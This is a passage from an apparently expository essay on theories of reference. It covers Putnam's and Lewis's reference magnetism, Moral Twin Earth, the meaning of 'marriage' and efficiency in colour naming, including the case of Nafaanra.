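The philosopher Michael Resnik defended the same distinction with a result from logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1987 that Putnam needs every condition on an interpretation to correspond to something the theory can express. But a consistent theory that is strong enough to express elementary arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. The theory therefore cannot express the condition that all its sentences are true, even though an interpretation can meet that condition.

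Most philosophers appear to side with Lewis and Resnik, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether newer versions of Putnam's argument, by Igor Douven, Barry Taylor and Tim Button, escape their objection. Lewis did not expect to win the debate, since Putnam could always ask how the words in the latest answer got their reference. In a 1991 letter he was content with a draw, which let him keep his view that "cat" does not refer to cherries.

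Lewis thought Putnam's reply was tempting because people assume that speakers decide how reference works, the way they decide the rules of a game. If they did, any rule they adopted would be one more thing they said, and so open to reinterpretation. Lewis concluded that "referring isn't just something we do", and that what we think and say does not settle what we refer to, or even what *kind* of fact settles it. Kawczyński's *Biosemantics and Magnetism as Metametasemantic Theories* discusses this further question of what makes one theory of reference correct rather than another.

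Lewis's distinction defends the causal reply against Putnam's objection but does not show that causes are enough to select one interpretation. *The metalinguistic perspective in mathematics* argues that the troublesome permutations are those that satisfy every constraint on speakers, and these constraints may include causal links. Exchanging cats with cherries breaks those links, but exchanging rabbits with their undetached parts might preserve them.

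Bas van Fraassen thought that no metaphysical assumptions were needed, because the paradox disappears once we consider the people who use a language and what they use it for. This is plausible for our own words, since an English speaker who wonders whether "cat" refers to cats is already using the word to ask the question. Van Fraassen's answer is less useful to Quine's linguist, who does not yet speak the language.

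### Lewis's ranking of properties

Lewis did not rely on causation to rule out the interpretation that exchanges "cat" and "cherry". He thought causes usually matter to reference because speakers associate words with causal descriptions, such as "the trees that are the source of my word 'beech'". But a description is part of a theory, so Putnam could reinterpret it. Lewis needed a constraint that did not come from speakers, and he found one in a 1980 paper by Gary Merrill. Merrill recommended it to realists, though he was not a realist himself.

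On this view, some things are better candidates for reference than others because of their own nature. Lewis's example of a poor candidate was an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, though we can still refer to it, as he did. He ranked the class of silver things above that of metal things, metal things above green things, and green things above grue things. (A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue.) A property is more *natural* the more closely it matches objective similarities and differences. If reference magnetism is right, words refer to the more natural candidates, other things equal.

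Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, explains in detail how this could work. The most natural properties are the perfectly natural ones, such as mass and charge, which Lewis expected physics to discover. The naturalness of any other property depends on the length of its shortest definition in a language that has predicates only for the perfectly natural properties, plus logical words such as "and", "not" and "every". We could measure that length by counting the logical connectives. Williams suggests adding up these lengths for all the words in an interpretation. The smaller the total, the more *eligible* the interpretation is.

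Eligibility competes with *fit*, which is how well an interpretation matches the way people use sentences. A simple formula, which neither Lewis nor Williams gives, illustrates the trade:

cost = *L* + *kE*

*L* is the total length of the definitions, *E* is the number of accepted sentences that the interpretation makes false, and *k* is the extra length worth accepting to avoid one false sentence. The correct interpretation is the one with the lowest *L* + *kE*.

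The permuted interpretation has the same *E* as the ordinary one, but its definitions also seem to need a description of the permutation, so it ranks below the ordinary one whatever *k* is. The same goes for quus, if the shortest definition of quus is the definition of addition plus an exception for large numbers.

When fit and eligibility favour different interpretations, the choice depends on *k*, the weight given to each false sentence. Suppose that people have often mistaken pyrites for gold. Interpreting their word as "gold" requires a definition of length 10 and makes 30 accepted sentences false, while "gold or pyrites" requires a definition of length 25 and makes only 5 false. The totals are 10 + 30*k* and 25 + 5*k*, and the lower total determines the interpretation. If *k* is below 0.6, the word refers to gold and people have made many mistakes. If *k* is above 0.6, it refers to both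 minerals and most of the sentences that seemed mistaken were true. Lewis admitted that it is vague how fit and eligibility should be balanced, and accepted that some indeterminacy would remain.

Williams gives a reason for including naturalness in a theory of language by connecting it to Lewis's account of scientific laws, on which the laws are the general statements in the simplest and most informative description of the world. How simple a description is depends on its vocabulary. A physicist could invent a predicate meaning "is such that all of physics is true" and state all of physics in one short sentence. Lewis prevented this by measuring simplicity in the language of perfectly natural properties. If the correct interpretation of a language is also the simplest theory that fits people's usage, then the naturalness of referents matters for the same reason.

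Williams finds possible independent support in Newton's word "mass". He thinks something settled whether it referred to rest mass or relativistic mass. But he notes that a causal theorist could explain this too, if rest mass has effects and relativistic mass does not.

### Why "table" does not refer to something in physics

If words are drawn toward the properties of physics, it is puzzling that we have long had words for sticks, cats and books, but only recently for the properties of quarks. Lewis raised this objection himself. He answered that the correct interpretation is the best on balance, and that interpreting "cat" or "book" as a word for a property of quarks would fit our usage very badly. Cats and pencils are still fairly natural, because the definitions that connect them to physics, though long, are much shorter than those for a random collection of things.

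This answer makes it hard to choose a single value of *k*. Suppose that a physical definition of "table" has a length of 1,000,000 and makes no accepted sentence false, while "has mass" has a length of 1 and makes 1,000 false. "Table" refers to tables only if *k* is at least about 1,000. But then "gold" refers to gold and pyrites together, because avoiding even one false sentence far outweighs having a slightly shorter definition. Naturalness then does little more than break ties. These lengths are invented, and a different way of measuring length might avoid the problem, but nobody has shown that one does.

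Williams agrees that Lewis's version has implausible commitments and considers several changes to it. One is "macronaturalism", on which some large-scale properties are natural in their own right. Another is "parochial eligibility", on which what counts as eligible depends partly on us. Either change would help the theory interpret "table" as referring to tables. But macronaturalism gives up the idea that all naturalness comes from fundamental physics, and parochial eligibility gives up the idea that the ranking is independent of the people whose words it is used to interpret.

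Interpretations on which all our words are about numbers are a more serious threat. In *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2006) doubts that such an interpretation would have to assign our words especially unnatural referents. If its definitions were shorter than the enormous ones for tables and cats, and it made every accepted sentence true, it would beat the ordinary interpretation at every value of *k*. Schwarz also imagines a community whose language has only three sentences, "it's raining", "it's snowing" and "the sun is shining". When the only sentence the community accepts is "it's snowing", requiring it to be true and to have natural referents does almost nothing to settle what it means.

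Two interpretations can also be equally natural. *The metalinguistic perspective in mathematics* describes a language with two names, "a" and "b", and one relation word, "R". On one interpretation, "a" is Janet, "b" is John and "R" means "is below". On another, "a" is John, "b" is Janet and "R" means "is above". Both interpretations make "aRb" true in the same situations, and "above" is no more natural than "below".

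Even someone who accepts the ranking can doubt that words tend to refer to more natural properties. Philosophers introduced "grue" with a single definition, and it refers to grue things although green is a far more natural property that fits most everyday examples. If one definition can override the tendency, it may be too weak to explain anything. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, allow that it could sometimes be stronger. If a theorist introduces a word for whatever plays a certain role, the word might refer to a much more natural property that almost plays the role, instead of the one that plays it perfectly.

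### Who decides what is natural

Lewis left it to physicists to discover the perfectly natural properties. But physicists test whether theories are true, and two theories can be equally accurate while using different categories. *Access to reference magnets bitter pill* (2017) describes a challenge from Tim Button and Jared Warren, who ask how we could know nature's divisions well enough to tell when our words have a single natural referent. For example, "electron" might apply to all electrons, or only to those that an ideal observer starting from Earth could discover, and every electron that anyone will ever discover fits both interpretations.

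Our words could refer to the more natural kind without our being able to tell, as "water" did in 1750. That answers the worry about reference, but it gives us no evidence that our categories are getting closer to the natural ones, because we would need some way to recognise those.

The American philosopher Theodore Sider goes further than Lewis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he extends naturalness from predicates to logical words, including "there is", which he thinks has one meaning best suited to describing the structure of the world. Lewis's measure of naturalness depends on the logical words used in definitions, so if those words can also have strange meanings, the indeterminacy may return. Sider's extension addresses this problem, but it requires an even larger assumption about the world's own categories. In 2018 Shamik Dasgupta challenged the objectivity of rankings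 of naturalness. People who preferred grue-like properties could have their own word for the properties they favoured and their own reasons for valuing theories that used them, and it is hard to say what they would be missing.

Lewis gave the perfectly natural properties several roles: everything else depends on them, they explain similarity, they appear in the laws of nature, and they are favored as the meanings of words. Dorr and Hawthorne suggest that the dispute would be more manageable if philosophers asked how many of these roles a single ranking of properties could play, rather than whether naturalness exists. The properties that appear in the laws of physics might well not be the ones favored as the meanings of words.

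### Whether Lewis believed it

Philosophers commonly attribute reference magnetism to Lewis, but Schwarz argues in *Against magnetism* that there is no evidence he ever endorsed it. On Schwarz's reading, Lewis was showing how someone who accepted Putnam's assumptions could escape the paradox. Lewis's own theory began with conventions. For example, English speakers try to say "it's raining" only when it is raining, and they know this about one another. Such conventions give whole sentences their truth conditions, but they do not determine what individual words refer to. There is no convention of meaning London by "London", only conventions for using sentences that contain the word.

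Schwarz agrees that Lewis used naturalness to interpret *thoughts*. If Mary orders mushroom soup, her behaviour fits both a desire for mushroom soup and a desire for mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. Lewis preferred the first interpretation partly because it is more natural. Naturalness would then affect language only indirectly, through the beliefs and intentions behind linguistic conventions.

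Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride disagree with Schwarz's reading, and cite letters in which Lewis defended natural properties as a constraint on reference. In his reply, *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz finds the letters compatible with his reading but points out stronger evidence against it that they had missed. In a footnote to a later paper, Lewis wrote that some things are by nature more eligible as referents, and that the more eligible one "wins by default" when speakers do nothing to prevent it. This suggests that Lewis accepted a modest version of the constraint, in which naturalness settles what use leaves open.

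### Whether magnetism supports convergence

Reference magnetism would support the convergence argument by favoring cats over cherries as the referent of "cat" even when no prediction can distinguish the two interpretations. *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem* (Dunaway and McPherson 2016) even applies it to moral words. But reference magnetism assumes an objective ranking of categories, which is close to what the single-target premise asserts, so anyone who doubts that premise will doubt the ranking for the same reasons.

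Lewis argues from the absurdity of the cherry interpretation to the need for a ranking, so his argument is not circular as a theory of reference. It would independently support the single-target premise if only a ranking could exclude the cherry interpretation, but causal contact seems able to exclude it without one. Quine's rabbits are a better test, because causation does not separate rabbits from their undetached parts. But magnetism does not clearly help there, because Lewis thought that undetached rabbit parts were only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all.

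Magnetism also doesn't make reference converge. As with "water", later corrections would only help people find out what their word already referred to. A large enough change in use can also move a word away from a natural kind, because fit with usage matters too. Once people regularly called jadeite "jade", an interpretation that covered both minerals fitted their usage better than one that covered only nephrite, although the combined category is less natural. The same could happen to a word someone has used to state a goal.

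Even a perfect ranking of possible meanings could leave more than one for a word to converge on. Lewis counted both mass and charge among the fundamental physical properties, so a definition of hydrogen by the mass of its atoms would be about as short as the chemists' definition by nuclear charge. The definition by mass would exclude heavy water from "water".

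## "Good" and "marriage": words for values and institutions

A chemist can find out what "water" refers to by analysing a sample, but goodness can't be sampled in this way. An anthropologist looking for a marriage finds two people, perhaps a certificate, and neighbours who treat the two in a particular way. People state many of their most serious aims in words like "good" and "marriage", so the convergence argument would be much less interesting if it covered only substances and stars. Boyd, who defended convergent realism about science, thought that "good" works much like a scientific term.

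### Goodness as a cluster of properties

Boyd set out this view in "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988). The members of some kinds share a cluster of properties that occur together because each helps to sustain the others, rather than a single hidden structure like H₂O. In health, for example, sleep, appetite and strength support one another, and a healthy person may still lack one of them. For Boyd, goodness is also a cluster. It includes things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, physical security and control over one's own life, and the social arrangements that help these goods sustain one another. On this view, whether a policy is good is a fact about human beings, and a whole society can get it wrong.

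On Boyd's view, "good" refers to this cluster because the cluster *regulates* how people use the word. Roughly, on the definition Väyrynen quotes in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, a term refers to a kind if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that kind. Suppose people in a town think it good to send eight-year-olds to work in the mills. The children fall ill and never learn to read, and after some decades people stop calling the practice good. If such corrections happen often enough, human needs regulate the word. Nobody needs a correct definition of goodness, but some people must be fairly skilled at finding out about it.

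Moral inquiry would then resemble science. Just as physicists use existing theory to build the instruments that test new theories, moral reasoners use their existing beliefs to judge new cases, and revise their principles when those judgments conflict with them. Political changes serve as experiments. For example, nobody could observe how women would do as doctors until some practised. Boyd thought people once disagreed about slavery and the divine right of kings partly because self-interest and bias distorted their reasoning, and that their later agreement shows they had been talking about the same thing.

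This is close to the reference premise, and it includes the feedback premise. But under Boyd's definition, a word refers only if its use tends toward truth, so the definition can't be used to show that the use of "good" has this tendency. The feedback for "good" is also weaker than the feedback from eating the wrong mushroom. A slaveholder who called slavery good could grow rich, and the people who suffered had little influence over how others used the word. Correction came through argument, revolt and war, and it depended on who had the power to make others listen.

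### Moral Twin Earth

Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, argue that Boyd's proposal leads to relativism, the view that what counts as good varies from one community to another. The "easy step" is to treat "good" like a word for a natural kind. Their main argument, first published in 1991, adapts Putnam's story about XYZ.

The people of Moral Twin Earth use "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" to judge actions, people and institutions. They usually try to do what they call good and give it special weight in their decisions, so a visitor from Earth would naturally translate their "good" as ours. In Väyrynen's version, people on Earth apply "good" to whatever maximises overall happiness, while Twin Earthlings apply it to actions they could will as a universal law, Immanuel Kant's test for whether an action is permissible. A different property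 therefore regulates the word on each planet.

Suppose that killing an innocent person would save many lives. The visitor calls the killing good and her twin says it is not good. If each word refers to the property that regulates its use, both may be right, just as people on two planets may both be right when they call different liquids "water". But Horgan and Timmons think the twin is clearly denying what the visitor asserted. They conclude that the two words have the same reference and that the speakers differ in their moral beliefs.

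Horgan and Timmons grant that natural properties regulate moral words, but they reject Boyd's step from what regulates a word to what it refers to. Either verdict on their story is awkward for the convergence claim. If they are right, the reference premise is false for moral words, and if the causal theory is right, two communities that both reason carefully can end up with moral words that refer to different properties.

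Väyrynen thinks Boyd can answer the objection because the story ends too early. If later reasoning brings the two communities into agreement, then the same property probably regulated both words from the start, and Boyd can agree that the speakers were contradicting each other. If the communities never agree, although neither is biased or unlucky, Väyrynen argues that they must differ in the role they give the word, the accuracy of their starting beliefs or the reliability of their methods. In each case, he says, it is no longer clear that they are talking about the same thing. One community might be reasoning quite reliably about some other property, "quoodness".

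This escape assumes moral realism, which implies that if two communities diverge, at most one is approaching the truth about goodness. Horgan and Timmons could also answer that the visitor and her twin are in conflict over an innocent person's life now, whatever their descendants come to believe. Väyrynen's defence of Boyd's theory doesn't depend on moral reasoning converging, so it gives us no reason to expect convergence.

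He also mentions an intermediate case from Boyd's later work. Two communities might develop incompatible ways of living that satisfy human needs about equally well. "Good" might then partially denote both versions of the good, as Field thought Newton's "mass" partially denoted two quantities.

### Whether the judgment is evidence

Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, questions whether anyone's judgment about the story is evidence of what "good" means. Putnam asked English speakers whether their own word "water" applies to an imaginary liquid. Horgan and Timmons ask them whether a word in an imaginary language they don't speak means the same as a word in their own. Knowing how to use a word does not enable a person to make that comparison. Someone can talk competently about elms without being able to tell which similarities in use would make a foreign word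 mean "elm". Children learn moral words early, and Dowell finds it implausible that doing so gives them the skills of a linguist translating an unknown language.

She offers an alternative based on the work of the American philosopher Ruth Millikan, who explains a word's meaning by what has kept the word in use. For example, when a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers take cover. Most slaps are false alarms, but enough coincide with danger to keep the habit going, so a slap means danger. Similarly, a blind child who knows water by its feel and taste can use "water" well at home, even if another liquid would fool her elsewhere. On this view, whether the two communities' words share a meaning depends on what has kept each word in use, and a feeling that the speakers disagree isn't evidence either way.

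Dowell's argument removes an objection to Boyd but doesn't show that Boyd is right. We would still need evidence that "good" survives because it tracks human needs. The word could instead survive because praising people makes them cooperate, or because it helps powerful people get others to obey them.

*One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* (Sinhababu 2018) revises the thought experiment so that it no longer depends on judgments about someone else's language. In the new version, you are in hospital after a spaceship crash, waiting to learn which planet you came from. Pushing a man off a bridge to save others seems wrong to you. A nurse then reports that your ship came from a planet where aggregate happiness regulates moral concepts, so the crash must have scrambled your moral judgment. You can believe all this and still wonder whether it is right to push him.

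"Water" seems different. If the nurse said you came from Putnam's Twin Earth, you might readily accept that your word "water" had always meant XYZ. Boyd's defenders can reply that doubts which persist after a brain injury are poor evidence. But a healthy person could raise the same question about her own upbringing, and learning what caused her to use "wrong" as she does would not obviously answer it. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* also argues against causal theories by making a comparison within one person.

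### What people say when asked

Horgan and Timmons expected most people to share their judgment. Park (2018), in *Moral Twin Earth*, tested this by giving a simplified version of the story to 116 Americans, 102 Singaporeans and 53 people with doctorates in philosophy, and asking whether the two speakers were talking about the same thing. Among the Americans, 28 percent sided with Horgan and Timmons and 70 percent gave the answer a causal theory predicts. Among the Singaporeans, the figures were 38 and 62 percent. The philosophers split almost evenly, 40 percent to 41, and the rest chose neither.

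Park was still trying to replicate these results when he published them. He suggests that different theories of reference may be true of different people, even within one culture. But people might also split like this if many found the question hard and guessed.

In *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, Khoo and Knobe separate the question of whether two speakers disagree from the question of whether at least one of them must be wrong. Horgan and Timmons treat the two questions together. In Khoo and Knobe's story, a man called Dylan tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. Jim says that Dylan did something morally wrong, and another speaker says that he didn't. Depending on the version, the other speaker is Jim's classmate, a member of an Amazonian tribe or an extraterrestrial. In the second of their three experiments, 521 people each rated one statement about one version of the story,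 from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The average ratings were as follows.

| Who disputes Jim's claim | "They disagree" | "At least one must be incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| A classmate | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| A member of an Amazonian tribe | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| An extraterrestrial | 5.8 | 4.2 |

People were almost as sure that Jim disagreed with the extraterrestrial as with his classmate, but in the extraterrestrial's case they were much less sure that one of the two speakers had to be wrong. The third experiment suggests that this was not just because one speaker was an alien. When an extraterrestrial said that Napoleon went into battle by helicopter, people mostly agreed that somebody had to be incorrect (5.2, compared with 3.7 for the stabbing).

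Khoo and Knobe compare moral disputes to a conversation in which one friend says "Let's get a coffee" and the other says "No, let's get a beer". The friends disagree, though neither has said anything false. People in a moral dispute may likewise be making incompatible proposals about what everyone in the conversation should accept. If so, the visitor and her twin can disagree even if their words refer to different properties, which would answer the objection to Boyd. The ratings for the extraterrestrial are all close to 4, the midpoint of the scale, so they show that people are unsure whether anyone must be wrong, not that they firmly deny it.

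The comparison with "water" is also less clear than the argument requires. Wisdom (2021) found in *A dose of reality for moral twin earth* that English speakers do not judge natural-kind terms as uniformly as Horgan and Timmons need them to. This fits the experiments in which people thought that XYZ both was and was not water.

### Magnets for moral words

Dunaway and McPherson accept the judgment that the two communities are talking about the same thing, and use reference magnetism to explain it. If one moral property is much easier to refer to than its rivals, "good" can refer to that property on both planets, even though the two communities apply the word differently.

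The attraction would have to be strong. Suppose each community has judged 1,000 actions, and 50 of those actions have one property but not the other. An interpretation on which the Twin Earthlings' word refers to the happiness property makes 50 of their judgments false. Under the formula we used for "gold", that interpretation wins only if the happiness property's definition is shorter than the other property's by more than 50*k*, where *k* is the extra length worth accepting to avoid one false sentence. Nothing in physics suggests so large a difference. A definition of either property in terms of mass and charge would have to describe human beings, so it would be very long. Defenders of moral magnets therefore need some moral properties to be natural in their own right, and those magnets would not be the fundamental physical categories that Lewis had in mind.

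Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, explains the stability of "wrong" without this kind of magnetism. In his account, the correct interpretation of people's thoughts is the one that makes them most reasonable, and moral facts help determine what is reasonable. If people blame one another for acts they call "wrong", and blame is reasonable only when an act really is wrong, then the correct interpretation is that their word refers to real wrongness, on both planets. But we would need to know something about what is wrong before we can work out what "wrong" refers to.

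In *Good on Twin Earth*, Sayre-McCord (1997) argues that we let chemists tell us what water is but don't think we should let scientists tell us what is good. Our view of what is good changes when our moral theory changes, and scientific findings matter only so far as that theory makes them relevant. He suggests that moral words refer to kinds that matter *normatively* (they bear on what we ought to do), whether or not those kinds are useful in causal explanations. "Good" could then refer to a single kind that a complete physical science would give us no reason to pick out.

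### Knowing both words and still having to choose

In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), the philosopher Matti Eklund raises a problem that remains even if we know exactly what every moral word refers to. Suppose that "good" refers to the happiness property on Earth and to the Kantian property on Moral Twin Earth, and that a killing has the first property but not the second. A visitor who has learned both languages can accept that the killing is good and that it is not twin-good, since both statements are true. She still has to decide whether to kill. She can ask which word she *should* follow, but the twins have their own word "should", and the answer may depend on which "should" she uses.

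Eklund calls moral realists "ardent" if they want reality itself to favour certain ways of acting. For them, "good" must do more than refer to a real property, since "twin-good" does that too. Eklund explores the idea that a word's role in deciding what to do determines its reference, so that two words with the same role could never refer to different things. This would rule out the visitor's predicament. But then the property that regulates people's use of a word would not fix its reference, and we would need to explain how a role determines exactly one property.

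If Eklund's rival words are possible, the last step of the convergence argument fails for moral goals. Even if the reference of "good" settled completely, a person who had resolved to do good and understood perfectly what the word refers to could still have reason to ask whether to pursue the twins' goal instead.

### Did the courts discover what marriage is?

In 1866 the English judge Lord Penzance defined marriage as the union for life of one man and one woman, to the exclusion of all others. The Netherlands opened marriage to same-sex couples in 2001. In 2003 the highest court in Massachusetts redefined civil marriage as the voluntary union of two persons as spouses. In 2015 the United States Supreme Court required every state to let same-sex couples marry. One can say either that the reformers discovered what "marriage" had always applied to or that they changed its meaning.

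The American philosopher Sally Haslanger's work on social kinds supports the first description. She extends externalism to words for social things: a word can refer to the type that its standard examples share, even if speakers describe that type wrongly. She also distinguishes the concept people think they are using from the one that guides their practice. For example, a school's staff may think that "parents" means mothers and fathers, but treat whoever looks after a child as the parent. Lord Penzance likewise described marriage as "for life" although he sat in a court that granted divorces. By the late twentieth century many legal systems no longer required spouses to stay together for life or gave husbands and wives different duties, and they had never required couples to be fertile. A reformer could argue that marriage, as people practised it, was already a partnership that two men or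 two women could form.

The same difficulty arose for a glass of water. The standard examples of marriage were all partnerships between two adults, and nearly all were also between a man and a woman. The examples don't determine which type matters. Haslanger thinks our legitimate purposes should help us choose, but supporters and opponents of reform disagreed about the purpose of marriage, and further study of married couples would not have settled that moral dispute.

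*Fixing Language* (2018), by the philosopher Herman Cappelen, supports the second description. Cappelen treats deliberate reform of a concept as an attempt to change what a word applies to. He thinks speakers can stay on the same topic even when the word comes to apply to different things, so people in 1950 and people today could both be talking about marriage. He also doubts that reformers have much control. If facts outside speakers' heads help determine meaning, a campaign or a new dictionary entry may fail to change a word as intended. On this view, the opponents were right that reform would change the meaning of "marriage", but it doesn't follow that the change was a mistake.

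A third possibility is that "marriage" went on meaning a union that a community recognises in a certain way, while communities began to recognise more unions. Similarly, when the United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, millions of people became eligible voters, but "eligible voter" did not change its meaning. This explanation fits the legal facts better than pure discovery does. If the state refused a couple spousal inheritance rights in 1990, the couple did not have those rights, though they may have been entitled to them.

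The feedback premise barely applies under any of the three descriptions. A single couple can be wrong about being married if the person who conducted the ceremony had no authority. But if registrars, courts and neighbours all treat a couple as married, and go on doing so, there is hardly any further fact for them to be wrong about.

Some social words refer to facts that don't depend on anyone's agreement. Prices rose in the Roman Empire when emperors put less silver in the coins, whether or not anyone had a word for inflation. A government that denied inflation would still find that its money bought less. Because inflation can happen without anyone recognising it, people can correct their use of "inflation" much as they can correct their use of "gold".

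### Kinds that respond to their names

Ian Hacking, who disputed LaPorte's history of jade, described another way a word and its referent can change together. People who learn how experts have classified them may change how they act or think of themselves. The experts then have to revise their beliefs about the group, and the revised description may change its members again. Hacking called this a looping effect and the groups it affects interactive kinds. Quarks, by contrast, are an indifferent kind, because what physicists call them has no effect on them.

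One of Hacking's main examples was multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it in patients who typically had two or three personalities. Within a decade, by his account, the average was 17. The patients' distress could be real throughout, but they had learned from doctors, books and television how someone with the condition behaved. The larger number then became part of what doctors looked for.

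Looping does not by itself change what a word refers to. "Multiple personality" may have referred to one condition whose symptoms changed, just as "London" refers to a city that has grown. Classification can also change things other than people. Breeders who write a standard for a breed of dog then produce dogs that fit it better. Hacking could answer that the dogs don't know the standard, whereas patients can accept, resist or perform a diagnosis. In either case, a close match between a description and the thing described is poor evidence that the category existed before it was described.

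In a simple model where speakers and the law each move toward the other, the point where they meet depends on where they started. Suppose speakers call people adults from the age of 24, while the law treats them as adults from 18. Every year speakers move a fifth of the way toward the law, and legislators move the law a tenth of the way toward the speakers. The gap shrinks by 30 percent a year, and both sides settle at 20. If speakers had started at 21, both would have settled at 19. If the law never moved, as the structure of gold never does, speakers would have ended up at 18 from either starting point.

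In this model, the base of the word "adult" is stable in that it eventually stops moving, and usage then fits the law exactly. But where it stops depends on where usage began, and it can move again. If, after usage and the law have settled, a new fashion makes speakers add three years to the age at which they call someone an adult, both will settle one year higher than before, and nothing will bring them back. The convergence argument requires a base that would correct usage wherever it started.

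A defender can answer that human needs limit how much institutions can change. A society whose families left infants without care would not last, so the causal regulation Boyd describes may partly apply to "marriage" too. But lasting societies have differed on whether a marriage could include more than two people and whether either spouse could end it before death.

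## Colour words and English vocabulary: the record of semantic change

Colour words are a good place to look for evidence of the strength premise, that correction by the world outweighs habit and fashion. A court can't change how a leaf reflects light, though it can change who counts as married. People also test colour words all the time, and someone who asks for the green bowl and receives the blue one notices the mistake at once. Linguists have recorded colour words in more than a hundred languages, and in one case they returned to the same language forty years later. For English, they have two centuries of digitised text and a historical record of word senses that covers about a thousand years.

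### How languages divide up colour

In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared colour naming in 20 languages and examined published reports on 78 others. They concluded that most languages gain colour words in a predictable order: first words for dark and light, then red, then green and yellow, then blue, then the rest. *Sunlight exposure cannot explain "grue" languages* (Hardy, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers have since simplified this sequence considerably, mainly because of the World Color Survey, which covered 110 unwritten languages. But the survey also confirmed strong regularities. For instance, no known language has separate words for blue and green but lacks separate words for red and yellow.

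Conway, Ratnasingam and colleagues (2019), in *Communication efficiency of color naming across languages provides a new framework*, argue that the evidence undermines the sequence, since its support comes from people's choices of the best example of each colour. Levinson, in *Yeli Dnye and the Theory of Basic Color Terms*, uses a language of Papua New Guinea to dispute the assumption that every language treats colour as a single domain and names all of it. An evolutionary study in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography broadly supports Berlin and Kay, but also finds extensive evidence that languages lose colour words as well as gain them.

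### Simplicity against accuracy

Terry Regier and his colleagues proposed that colour vocabularies are similar because they solve the same problem, which is to let people communicate precisely with little mental effort. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, turned this idea into a precise theory. In their model a speaker has a colour in mind, says a word, and a listener works out what colour she probably meant. The speaker's idea is slightly blurred, because she can't perfectly distinguish similar shades. The theory trades off two quantities, both measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely:

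- **Complexity** is how much information the choice of word carries about the speaker's idea. It is zero if she uses one word for everything.
- **Accuracy** is how much information the word gives the listener about the colour itself.

Suppose a language has to cover only four shades (scarlet, crimson, navy and royal blue), which come up equally often. The speaker never confuses a red with a blue. But when she has one of the reds in mind, there is a one-in-four chance that the colour was really the other red, and the same is true of the blues.

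| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One word for all four shades | 0 | 0 |
| One word for the reds, one for the blues | 1 | 1 |
| One word for scarlet and navy, one for crimson and royal blue | 1 | 0.19 |
| A separate word for each shade | 2 | 1.19 |

The third vocabulary is as complex as the second and far less useful. The fourth is the most accurate, but it doubles the complexity of the second for only 0.19 extra bits of accuracy. To compare them, Zaslavsky and colleagues calculate

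complexity − *β* × accuracy,

where *β* is the importance of accuracy relative to simplicity and a lower score is better. If *β* is 1.03, the second vocabulary wins. The fourth beats it only if *β* is above about 5.3. So there is no single most efficient vocabulary, but a series of them, one for each value of *β*.

Zaslavsky and colleagues applied this to the names that speakers of English and the World Color Survey's languages gave to 330 colour chips. On average, a language fell only about 0.18 bits short of the theoretical limit, with *β* at about 1.03. To check that the test was not too easy, they made 39 variants of each language by rotating its categories around the colour circle, so that a word for red might cover orange, then yellow, and so on. For 93 percent of the languages, the real system did better than every variant. The theory also correctly predicted that some languages would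 have colour regions that speakers name inconsistently, which is close to Levinson's point.

One prediction was clearly wrong. In the most efficient simple vocabularies, yellow gets its own word before black, white and red do, but real languages with few colour words have words for those three and no prominent word for yellow.

The measure of complexity is also open to criticism. In the table, the sensible pair of words and the bizarre pair are equally complex, although the bizarre pair would surely be harder to learn. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, discuss this problem and report a 2025 finding that the measure often does not increase when a language gains exact synonyms. In the same study, a model with additional pressures fitted some of the data better. But Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) found evidence in favour of the theory.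 In their comparison, efficiency distinguished real colour systems from hypothetical ones better than convexity, which is the tendency of a category to include every shade between its members.

### Nafaanra in 1978 and 2018

Researchers need records of the same language at different dates to see how its colour words changed, because comparing many languages at one time can't show this. They have such records for Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Ivory Coast. Blum-Smith, Brugman and colleagues (2025) describe the change in *If you can distinguish, you can express*. Nafaanra had three colour terms in 1978, for light colours, dark colours, and warm or reddish ones, and ten in 2018. The three old words were still in use, but each covered a smaller range of colours.

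In *The evolution of color naming reflects pressure for efficiency* (2021), Zaslavsky and four colleagues measured how far the language was from the theoretical limit of efficiency at each date, and found it close both times. They also simulated random drift that kept colour categories reasonably structured but did not favour efficient ones. They found that such drift would have been unlikely to leave the language so close to the limit.

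This is probably the best evidence in the historical record for a strong corrective pressure on word use. Nafaanra's colour vocabulary more than tripled in forty years without becoming noticeably inefficient. But the evidence covers only one language at two dates, and its speakers were in contact with Twi and English. If they had copied distinctions from languages that were already efficient, Nafaanra could have stayed efficient without much correction. However, Blum-Smith and colleagues point out that the new Nafaanra terms do not cover the same ranges as the English ones.

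The pressure also didn't keep any word's meaning fixed. A Nafaanra speaker in 1978 could use the dark term for a green leaf or a blue cloth. Hardy and colleagues note that the language now has distinct terms for green and blue. The leaves hadn't changed, and the older usage wasn't a mistake, since it was close to the best possible with three words. Three words can carry at most 1.58 bits and ten words at most 3.32, so the extra words let speakers be more accurate but make the vocabulary more complex.

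### Physics, eyesight or needs

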